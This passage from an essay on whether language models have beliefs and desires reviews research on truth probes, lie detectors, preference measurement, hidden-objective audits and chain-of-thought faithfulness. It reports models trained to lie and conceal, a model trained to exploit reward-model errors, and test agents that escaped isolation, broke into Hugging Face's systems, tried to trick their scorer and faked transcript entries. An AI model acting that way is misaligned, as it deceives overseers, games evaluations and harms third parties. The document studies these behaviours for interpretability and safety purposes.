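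Two papers from 2025 had already reached different conclusions about how general these directions are. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions in more capable models but not in weaker ones. It acknowledges that its probes may not measure truth, and it did not examine whether models use the directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks mostly pointed in different directions and transferred only when they were aligned. It counts two directions as nearly perpendicular if their cosine similarity is below 0.5, a loose standard because 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Its probes also predicted whether a model's own answer was correct, rather than whether a statement in the model's input was true.

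In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides could be right. When a probe trained on one subject fails on another, the two subjects may still share a direction that the first was not enough to reveal. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of dishonesty.

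In the sycophancy case, the researchers asked the model a science question to establish its answer, then asked again after adding a short biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as lying. But the model may sometimes have changed its belief, because an expert's opinion is evidence, just as a person might sincerely defer to a professor of mathematics. Some of the probes' apparent errors could therefore be errors in the labels.

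The other test separated truth from what a user expects. The model's text contained either a true statement or a false one after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as lies, since the user had asked for falsehoods. With these labels, a probe for literal truth would score near 0 and a probe for what the user expected would score near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they hardly distinguished the two kinds of statement in this setting.

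When the researchers trained a probe on all the subjects together, it did well on all of them. They then removed the direction it had found, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each worked on every subject. This makes it hard to identify any one direction as the model's mark of truth. The joint probe may also have combined several narrower states without finding anything that the subjects share.

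An intervention on a smaller Llama model supports this second suspicion. For 1,024 factual questions, the researchers measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one subject raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The directions that came closest to meeting the standard of use therefore fell short on uniformity, and the general direction, though uniform, did badly on use. These effects are small, and a test of factual knowledge probably favours directions trained on facts. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be good enough for monitoring a model even if the model does not rely on it.

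### Testing a probe on lies

If probes could read a model's beliefs, they should be able to detect lies. On a common definition, a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. To test a lie detector, researchers therefore need models that they know are lying. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe the sky is blue, may have come to believe it is green, or may have learned only to produce the words.

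Showing which of these is the case already requires a way to read the model's beliefs. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that this makes the test partly circular, because researchers can check a detector only on lies they can already detect in some other way. The paper surveys seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal something, and finds limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

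Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute therefore trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer. One of them learned that its user was a woman and that it should deny knowing this. When asked directly, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew, then told the user that it had no such information. The training text included such reasoning, so the model might only have been repeating it. The researchers therefore gave it tasks where the belief mattered indirectly, such as translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, and it chose the feminine form "allée". Across such tasks, models of this type behaved as if they held the trained belief 60% of the time when built on one base model and 78% when built on the other. Some of the tasks had acceptable answers that didn't depend on the user's sex, so even a firm belief would not have produced 100%.

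The researchers tested two activation probes. One was trained on factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. The other read the model's activations at the point where it answered yes or no when asked whether it had just lied. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a probe detects and the share of honest answers it correctly identifies as honest. On ordinary models instructed to lie about trivia, the probes had median scores of 0.85 and 0.81. On the models trained to lie, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5.

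Part of this fall may be due to the threshold the researchers set for calling something a lie. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so they ranked lies above honest answers much more often than chance. An earlier paper also had a problem with its threshold. It reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but Cooney and colleagues found an error in the calibration code, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

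The researchers also tested whether training or the type of lie was responsible. When a model was instructed, rather than trained, to conceal the user's sex, the probe that used the follow-up question scored 0.85, while the other was near chance. Training therefore seems to have changed something that the follow-up probe relied on, whereas the other probe never worked for this kind of lie. A third method, in which another language model read the written reasoning, scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

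Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence. They think a detector's score could more plausibly serve as one clue among many in an investigation. An encouraging result for probing is that detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights, though the researchers established this only for lies told on instruction.

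### Belief and acceptance

A host who isn't sure whether a guest can eat nuts may leave them out of every dish, acting as though he were allergic without believing that he is. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) follow the philosopher Michael Bratman in calling this acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on. They argue that language models might accept claims without believing any of them, and that probes could not distinguish acceptance from belief.

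The four standards do not obviously exclude acceptance. A model that accepts that Paris is in France is accurate on this point. What it accepts may be fairly coherent and cover many subjects, and acceptance by definition guides what the model does. Friedman and Duede say philosophers distinguish the two by how they vary. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance also responds to what is at stake. The host would stop treating her guest as allergic if the question came up in a quiz about him, though she had learned nothing new.

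One proposal is to vary the stakes and the context and watch what a model does. It treats a conversation as the model's environment, and suggests changing the model's training or standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation is available to it. The proposal compares this with research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Scientists had studied the fish by applying signals to the whole body. They realized only after observing the fish hunt that such signals resemble communication, while prey produces narrow, local ones. When they then used local signals, they found a filtering mechanism that nobody had known to look for.

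Friedman and Duede do not reject work on internals, but they doubt that it matters most. They also think that studying a model's behaviour can answer many practical questions about steering or trusting it, without deciding whether it has beliefs. Someone who only wants to know when a model will give bad advice might agree, but a radical interpreter can't leave the question of belief open, because she is trying to find out what the model believes.

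A defender of probing can answer that the objection applies to the statements researchers have used so far, and not to probes as such. Nothing prevents a researcher from reading the same probe while she varies the stakes. She may even have to, because behaviour alone does not separate belief from acceptance. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 that a mushroom in a photograph is edible. In a quiz that awards 1 point for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one, answering "edible" has an expected value of

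0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.9.

If someone wants to eat the mushroom, a good meal might be worth 1 and a poisoning −1,000. Recommending it then has an expected value of

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −49.05.

A model with a perfectly stable belief should therefore answer "edible" in the quiz and advise against eating the mushroom at dinner. A model that merely accepted that the mushroom was edible for the purposes of the quiz could give the same two answers, so the difference would be internal. The state behind the quiz answer behaves like a belief if it stays the same at dinner, and like an acceptance if it changes even though the photograph is the same.

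The experiment would need further controls. Friedman and Duede mention the view that belief is fragmented, so that what someone believes depends on the context. For example, a woman may know her bank code at the keypad but be unable to recite it over the phone. A state that changed between the quiz and the dinner might therefore be a fragmented belief rather than acceptance. To tell the two apart, the researcher would have to change the context while keeping the stakes fixed. She would also have to check that the probe still worked at dinner, since Poulis and colleagues found that adding a single question can rotate a truth direction by almost 90 degrees. She could do this by including statements with nothing at stake, such as "Paris is in France", in both conversations. If the readings for those statements also shifted, a problem with the probe would be the more likely explanation.

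## Desire in language models

Suppose a model considers a mushroom 95% likely to be edible. Whether it recommends the mushroom depends on its desires as well as its beliefs. A model with the same credence but no concern for the diner's life might recommend it. To explain the advice, an interpreter therefore has to identify the model's desires too, and "desire" can mean several things.

Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's (1984) definition of desire, on which someone who desires an outcome tends to do whatever would produce it if their beliefs were true. For example, a man who wants his garden to survive a drought might water it with a hose and, if the council bans hoses, carry out his bathwater. The definition also covers actions based on false beliefs. If the man wants healthy roses and believes that salt is good for them, he will show that desire by salting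 them.

The man also has a preference ordering. He would rather lose the lawn than the roses, and the roses than the apple tree. Finally, he may have an internal state that represents the garden as alive and drives what he does, which is what representationalism requires.

A disposition to act, a preference ordering and an internal representation can each occur without the others. Ivy grows around a drainpipe towards the light, but few people would say that anything inside it represents reaching the light. Someone can rank the candidates in a foreign election and never do anything to help her favourite. A man's internal representation of a healthy garden might be a memory of last summer, and it is a desire only if it leads him to make the garden healthy.

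### One game under two roles

A language model can write the lines of almost any character. Its developers train it to write mostly as a helpful assistant, but a user can ask for a pirate or a miser. If the miser's lines express a desire for gold, the network does not necessarily have that desire. An actor playing Macbeth says he wants the crown without wanting it himself. But an actor clearly has desires of his own, whereas a network might have none apart from those of the characters it produces.

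Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper in a Federal Reserve staff series, gave models the same decision in different roles. In the dictator game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B accepts, A keeps the rest. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a player who wants only money should offer nothing. In one version, the model advised Player A. In another, it took the role of Player A. In a third, the prompt was in the first person, and the model divided the pot with the user. These are the average offers that the paper's estimates imply:

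| Model | Advising Player A | Playing Player A | First person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An interpreter who took Mistral Small 3.1 to be a single agent might conclude that it wants Player A both to keep the money and to share it. She could instead ascribe desires to two consistent characters, an adviser who wants her client to do well and a player who wants to be fair. But one character could also give both answers, since a generous person might truthfully tell a client that offering nothing pays best. The interpreter has to decide whose desires she is describing before she can say whether the answers conflict.

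Cook and colleagues also asked models to answer as one of 60 invented people, each with a job, a home town and a personality. The choice of person explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but at most about 6% for each of the other models tested. When Mistral Small 3.1 answered as an accountant called Kathleen, it still offered 45% of the pot but gave reasons suited to an accountant. In most of these models, then, the tendency to share seems to belong to something more stable than the assigned person, which could be the network itself or the assistant character it was trained to produce.

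### Goldstein and Levinstein on dispositions to act

On an interpretationist view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objection that a language model cannot act because it only produces text. They reply that a person who could communicate only through text would still have desires, and that some models now control robot arms. They find better evidence in coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. A coding agent can break a request into smaller tasks, write the code, test it, and try something else when its plan fails, much as the gardener switched from the hose to bathwater.

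They also describe three complications: users set these agents' goals, each session usually starts without memory of earlier ones, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt. The first seems the least serious. A plumber may want a boiler to work only because a customer asked him to fix it, but he still wants it to work.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability a greater threat. If a slight change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as using a range of means to promote one goal. One possible answer they suggest is that each session produces a separate agent, so the agent in a session about chess would want to win at chess even if the one in a session about poetry had no interest in the game.

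This answer needs evidence of stability within a session, because if every change in behaviour showed that a new agent had appeared, no behaviour could count as unstable. The chess agent, for example, should still try to win after the user rephrases the rules or talks about the weather.

Alternatively, a model might have one stable goal in all its sessions, such as pleasing the user. It would say different things to different people without changing its beliefs, and the varying answers would be evidence of lying. But an interpreter has to specify in advance what pleases a user, or she can make this goal fit any behavior, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed for reward functions in general. Refusals are hard to explain by this goal, since a model that declines a dangerous request displeases the person who made it.

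Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have stable enough dispositions. They recommend testing how a model's strategy in a game changes with the prompt, as the dictator game experiments do. They also think representationalists will find the question easier to settle, because researchers can examine a model's internal states directly.

### Rankings from paired choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known evidence that models have preferences. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and presented them in pairs to 23 language models, which had to choose one by answering "A" or "B". They asked about each selected pair 20 times, 10 in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

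They then looked for utilities that would predict these choices. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a coffee mug 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

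For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of the choices not used to fit them, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. More capable models were generally more predictable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options contained a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility.

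Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, including disturbing ones that place an AI's own existence above human well-being. The choices directly test a weaker claim, that the model has a coherent preference ordering. A program that always chose whichever outcome came first alphabetically would have complete preferences and no cycles. It would fail the test with gambles, but a system that reported how good most people would consider each outcome might pass that too. The ordering could then be the public's or the assistant character's, and the network might have no tendency to bring about any of the outcomes.

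The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from activations. The probes were near chance in a Llama model with 1 billion weights and almost as accurate as the fitted utilities in one with 70 billion. The larger model's activations therefore carry information about the ranking. To show that the model uses this information as a goal, researchers would have to alter the activations and find that its choices changed as a result.

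The model's answers may also be unstable. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, it picks each outcome in 10 of its 20 answers, and the method records this as indifference. GPT-4o chose its preferred outcome 90.3% of the time on average, so most of its answers can't have followed this pattern. But because "A" and "B" were the only permitted answers, a slight, consistent bias could still produce a ranking for a model with no real preference. Cook and colleagues cite other work from 2024 and 2025 that questions the reliability of such evaluations and finds framing effects that a stable utility function would not produce.

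### How framing changes a preference

Cook and colleagues fitted a utility function to the dictator game as well. If Player A offers a share p, the offer's value to A is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0).

The first term is the money A keeps. The number α measures how much A dislikes keeping more than half, and β measures how much A dislikes giving more than half away. If both are zero, offering nothing is worth 1 to A and offering half is worth 0.5. If α is 1, offering nothing is worth 0, so an equal split is better. The estimate of α was about 1.5 for Mistral Small 3.1, compared with about 0.4 in a review of experiments on people. Estimated aversion to inequality was also higher in most of the other models than it typically is in people.

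These estimates depend on what the models believed about the game. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified an offer of 40% by saying that offers of 40 to 50% are "commonly accepted". That would be a good reason in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in the dictator game a refusal leaves Player A with everything. Phi 4 might have wanted to be fair, or it might have wanted money and misunderstood the rules. In the second case, an interpreter who assumed that it understood the rules would wrongly conclude that it wanted to be fair.

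The researchers then disguised the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs. A trader could offer an institutional buyer a discount, but would receive the full price if the buyer refused. Models offered much less in this version, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. This change is evidence of an unstable preference only if the model ought to regard the two situations as alike. Someone with a stable desire to be fair to people might see no reason to give a discount to an institution such as a bank.

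The models' behaviour in another task was harder to defend. Each model was told to maximize lifetime income while playing an unemployed worker who received a daily benefit and could accept a permanent job at a stated wage. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit, which no degree of patience or impatience could justify.

Cook and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They recorded how these differed between prompts that described the model as "rationally optimizing" and prompts that described it as "fair and equitable". Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations moved offers in the dictator game towards zero or towards half, even though the researchers had derived it from the currency version. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 made more equal offers. The difference may represent a goal of fairness, but since the researchers found it by telling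 the model what kind of agent to be, it may equally represent the character the model should play.

### Writing for pandas

A ranking is a poor guide to what a model will do if nothing in the model works to bring the higher-ranked outcomes about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would make an effort to get what they had chosen. This study comes closest to testing desire in Stalnaker's sense. Their plain-language account of it has the title *Do LLMs Have Desires?*

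The researchers first used the paired-choice method to rank outcomes for each of seven models. The outcomes were political policies and lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The rankings were coherent and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The researchers then asked each model to enter a writing competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund a stated outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. Each model wrote pairs of entries on the same subject, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without knowing about the outcomes.

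If the models had tried harder for the outcomes they preferred, the entries they wrote for those outcomes should have won more often. In 8,400 comparisons covering essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations, these entries won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The win rate did not rise when the differences in utility were larger, or when the models were allowed to reason before writing essays.

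The same judges could detect other changes in quality:

| Comparison | Share won by the first kind of entry |
|---|---|
| Higher-ranked outcome against lower-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a great effort against not told | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

So the models could write better than they did by default. Describing the writer as "world-class" instead of "skilled" had more effect than changing what the writer would achieve, which fits the idea that a model produces the work of whatever character the prompt describes.

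One possible explanation is that the models did not believe the sponsor existed. On Stalnaker's definition, a desire to save pandas leads to better essays only if the writer believes that better essays will save pandas. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* responds that harmful outcomes did change the models' work in the same setting, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model trained to avoid helping with biological weapons might write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not it believes that anyone will build one.

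The models might also have had desires that this test couldn't detect, just as a conscientious translator does the same work for a charity she loves as for one she merely tolerates. Zhou and Ackerman did not compare the models with people, so nobody knows how much better human writers would do for a cause they preferred. They also did not test the most advanced models. Their result is good evidence that the paired choices did not reveal anything that motivated these models to write well, but much weaker evidence that the models had no desires at all.

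Other behaviour may follow preferences more closely. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' reports of their motivation agreed with the tasks they chose. A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?* cited this finding and received the reply that a model that reports liking a task may only be predicting that it will do the task well. The study also varied the task, whereas Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and varied what the model would achieve by doing it.

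### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers can test methods for identifying a model's goals on a model whose intended goal they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model an objective and asked four teams to identify it without telling them what it was. The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about these errors. One supposed error was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit many of these errors and to avoid revealing that it did so.

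Three teams had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it. Anthropic researchers later gave the same problem to an AI agent, which succeeded in 13% of its investigations, and in 42% when it could combine the findings of many investigations. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Auditors found the behaviour more easily when researchers had trained it into the model with documents than with examples of the behaviour.

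Researchers in these audits know what they trained the model to do, but that doesn't establish whether the model has that objective as its own goal. If it adds chocolate to a soup recipe, it might want a high score and believe that chocolate will earn one. It might have learned a collection of separate habits, including adding chocolate. Or it might be imitating the kind of assistant it would expect such training to produce.

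Marks and colleagues found that the model also exploited errors it had only read about. Trained habits can't easily explain this, but imitation could. A better test would be to tell the model that the reward model has changed and now gives lower scores for chocolate. If the model wants a high score, it should leave the chocolate out. If it keeps adding chocolate, it is probably doing so from habit.

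Access to the training data also makes an audit easier, but in a way that may not help a radical interpreter, because a team that finds the invented documents can guess the objective without learning anything about the model's states. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence that models trained to conceal something held the beliefs that researchers had tried to give them. Researchers also need to check whether models hold the goals planted in them. Until they do, a successful audit shows that the team recovered the training target, and researchers can only presume that this target is the model's goal.

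### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had planted the aim behind the break-in. The test, called ExploitGym, required each agent to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and prove its success by submitting a secret piece of data called a flag. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the programs could not be broken into this way.

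METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to study what the agents were trying to do. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

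There is strong evidence against the rival explanation that the agents mainly wanted to steal the answers. They already had a method of producing the flag for any task, which they had developed within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026). They had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags, so they did not simply submit them. Many were also confident that their own tasks were impossible, which gave them little reason to look for a legitimate solution. A few agents may still have hoped to find something useful in other systems' attempts.

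The agents were wrong about the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting its flag. An interpreter who knew this, but did not know what the agents believed, might conclude that they did not want to pass, because they had the means to pass and kept looking for something else. Their behaviour makes sense only if they wanted to pass and had a false belief about the scorer, just as the gardener's salt makes sense once one knows what he believes about roses.

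Many of the agents wanted to alter the records of their own actions, possibly to hide what they had done from people. But in every case METR examined, the agents stated in their reasoning that the purpose was to deceive the automated scorer. That reasoning may not be reliable, but the agents also showed no apparent interest in altering it, as they might have if they had been worried about human readers.

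The records are less clear about whether some agents came to want access to other systems for its own sake. One leading coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no connection between its systems and the test. This suggests that the attack was only a means, but the coordinator's transcript ended soon afterwards. A large share of the other agents, including the most important organizers of the attack, had also stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside their control ended them. The fall in activity that followed is therefore weak evidence of what they wanted.

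It is also unclear whether each agent wanted to pass its own test, to help the others, or to do as it was told. Some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments to get information for the group, and agents wrote about wanting to help their peers. But participants often had little to lose, because the agents who recruited them often chose those with little of their budget left. One recruiter told a participant that it could no longer score anyway. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. METR did not investigate this because it was outside the agreed scope.

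The case bears on Goldstein and Levinstein's question about stability. About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model, and agents in hundreds of separate sessions pursued the same aim for days, changing their methods when one failed. Their aim was much more persistent than a choice between a parrot and a mug. But the sessions weren't independent, because the agents read one another's messages. A few coordinators also assigned much of the work, so the persistence may have been partly a property of the group.

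METR had to rely heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts. Copies of Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that Sol often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. The agents had also faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the fakes METR found were small tests.

The investigators could not rerun the main model under different conditions either, because OpenAI had deactivated it. If someone could, it would be useful to convince an agent that nobody would check how it had obtained its flag. An agent that wanted only to pass should then submit the flag and stop, while one that wanted to help the group, or was following its assignments, might carry on.

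## Getting a system's thoughts put into words

METR's investigators learned what the Hugging Face agents wanted mostly by reading reasoning the agents had written in English. Such reasoning is the most convenient evidence an interpreter can have, if it reports what the system thinks. Chalmers proposes an ideal version of this evidence, which he calls a thought log. It would be a running list of a system's propositional attitudes, with the type, proposition and any strength of each.

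His example is a chess program. Its log might record, in order, the goal of winning the game, the judgement (with a credence of 0.8) that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

The log has to record propositions as well as concepts. If the concepts of a flood and a town are active in a system that controls a dam, the system may be judging that the town will flood or that it won't. The log also has to record which attitude the system takes toward each proposition, because "the town will flood" could be a forecast, a goal, or an assumption made for the sake of argument.

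No log of a system's attitudes could be complete. Someone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or cats can fly, and any other sentence could replace "cats can fly", so the list never ends. Chalmers suggests recording only the judgements and goals that are active at the time, or only the most important attitudes, or only those that match a query such as "anything about the operator". A better log would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it. Some entries might need new notation, since a system could have thoughts that no human sentence expresses.

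### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Chalmers describes this text as "pre-interpreted" because it already consists of sentences, some of which state goals or probabilities. It could serve as a partial thought log if it were faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

To test faithfulness, researchers change the reasoning or the prompt and observe what happens to the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the main results. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted errors into them, and the models often gave the same answers. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put biased hints in the prompts, and the models acted on hints that their reasoning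 never mentioned. For example, a model might answer C to a chemistry question but switch to B when the prompt adds that a professor favours B. If its reasoning then argues for B from chemistry alone, it has left out the hint that changed its answer.

If a model gives the same answer without a written step, that step may still have been part of its reasoning, because the model may also have computed it internally. The hint experiments are harder to dismiss, but they detect only when a model fails to mention an influence that researchers planted. They also used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't establish how often the newest models leave out their reasons.

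Šekrst and Geld trace the problem to training, which rewards a chain of thought for leading to the right answer, not for describing the model accurately. Written reasoning is better evidence when a task is too hard for the model to do without it, because the text then has to contain the intermediate results. The messages between the Hugging Face agents have a similar advantage, because agents in separate sessions relied on them to coordinate.

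Even a perfectly faithful chain of thought would need to be interpreted. A robot's chain of thought could always use "left" where we would write "right", and the reverse, with later layers correcting for the swap when the robot moves. If an experimenter changed "left" to "right" in the text, the robot would turn the other way, so the text would pass every test of whether the robot depends on it. But anyone who read it as English would get the directions backwards. Training on human writing makes such a code unlikely, which is a good reason to read the text as English, but that reason comes from how the system was trained rather than from the text itself. A chain of thought gives Lewis's interpreter more of Karl's speech, and the interpreter still has to work out what it means.

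### Words a model is poised to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for thoughts that a model could put into words but hasn't. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Their method, the Jacobian lens, turns the activations at one layer into a ranked list of words.

A language model's last layer ends in a list of numbers, which a fixed table W converts into a score for each word or piece of a word in the vocabulary. The researchers calculated how a slight change in an earlier layer's activations would change the last layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to get a table J for each layer. For activations h, the lens then gives

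word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where "norm" adjusts the scale and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities.

The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context. Suppose that, in three contexts, the same small change raises the score of "lemon" by 0.4, 0 and 0.5, and changes the score of "the" by 0.9, −0.8 and −0.1. The average is 0.3 for "lemon" and 0 for "the". So the change generally makes the model more likely to say "lemon", now or later, while its effect on "the" depends on the surrounding text.

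In one experiment, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. The model wrote only the sentence about the painting. Telling a model to ignore a concept also made it appear in the lens, though less often than telling the model to concentrate on it.

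These lists are closer to a log of concepts than a log of thoughts. In a model trained to exploit errors in reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". This is a useful clue for an auditor, but it doesn't show whether the model wanted reward or only represented that its answers would receive it. The basic lens is also limited to single vocabulary items. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues (2024) that recovers some of the missing structure. One probe finds the names in a text, another finds the countries, and a third determines which name the model has linked with which country, giving propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But someone has to choose the categories beforehand, and the method doesn't identify attitudes such as goals.

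The lens also misses information that a model uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the same passage with two tasks. When they asked what tense the events were in, "past" appeared in the lens as the model read the passage. When they asked it only to predict the next word, "past" never appeared, although the model's prediction was in the right tense. The lens can express at most a tenth of the total variation in the model's activations. So even if a concept doesn't appear in the lens, the model may still be using it.

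Lewis distinguished a list of Karl's beliefs in our language from a list in Karl's own. The lens comes closer to producing the second kind, since it describes a state by the words the state disposes the model to use. The interpreter still needs to know what those words mean. But if a state stands for the same thing as the word it produces, whatever determines the meaning of the model's words also determines the content of these states, and she would not have to work out the two separately.

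### Asking about a planted thought

An interpreter could also ask a system what it is thinking. To check the answer, she needs an independent record of the state it is supposed to describe. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment on people in which the researchers had such a record, by Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005). Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Many didn't notice, and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

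With a language model, researchers can create the internal state themselves. They record the activations that go with a concept, add them to the model's activations during a conversation, and ask whether it notices anything. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports Jack Lindsey's 2025 finding that models can sometimes detect the added activations and name the concept.

A model's success rate in such an experiment means little without its false alarm rate. Suppose a model reports detecting a thought in 60 of 100 trials with a planted concept and in 55 of 100 trials without one. Planting the concept then made hardly any difference. Naming the right concept is stronger evidence, because a guess would rarely be correct.

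Gurnee and colleagues tried a version in which they began the model's answer for it with a claim to have detected a thought. With nothing planted, its most likely next word was "elephant". They then planted the lens direction for a concept, such as lightning, in the user's message. The model named the planted concept in most trials, and lightning had no strong effect on its answer until it had to name the thought. Because the claim of detection was already written, this experiment doesn't show how often the model would raise a false alarm by itself. In the case with nothing planted, the lens had shown "elephant" while the model was still reading the question, so the model was reporting a concept that was present in its activations and was wrong only in attributing it to the experimenters.

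The lens direction for "lightning" is by definition one that disposes the model to say "lightning", so one might object that success was guaranteed. To obtain concepts without using the lens, the researchers also recorded the activations just before the model responded to "Tell me about lightning" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a part that the lens could express, typically only 6 to 7% of the variation, and the remainder.

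They tested both parts by asking the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Just before it answered, they swapped its choice for another, such as rugby for soccer, and checked whether the new item was among the model's five most likely answers:

| What they swapped | New item among the top five |
|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% |
| Part of the concept that the lens can express | 59% |
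| Remainder of the concept | 5% |

The researchers had scaled both parts of the concept to the same size, so the difference can't be due to the strength of the intervention. When they also held the lens readings fixed, the effect of the remainder disappeared. In this model, a concept has to enter a small, special part of the activations before the model can report it, so asking the model is a poor way to find out about anything outside that part.

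Being able to report a concept is also different from knowing why one acted. Šekrst and Geld cite the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who distinguished people's reports of what they were attending to from their explanations of their behaviour, which require further inference. When a model correctly reports a planted concept, that is evidence that models can give the first kind of report, but it doesn't make a model's explanation of its own answer trustworthy.

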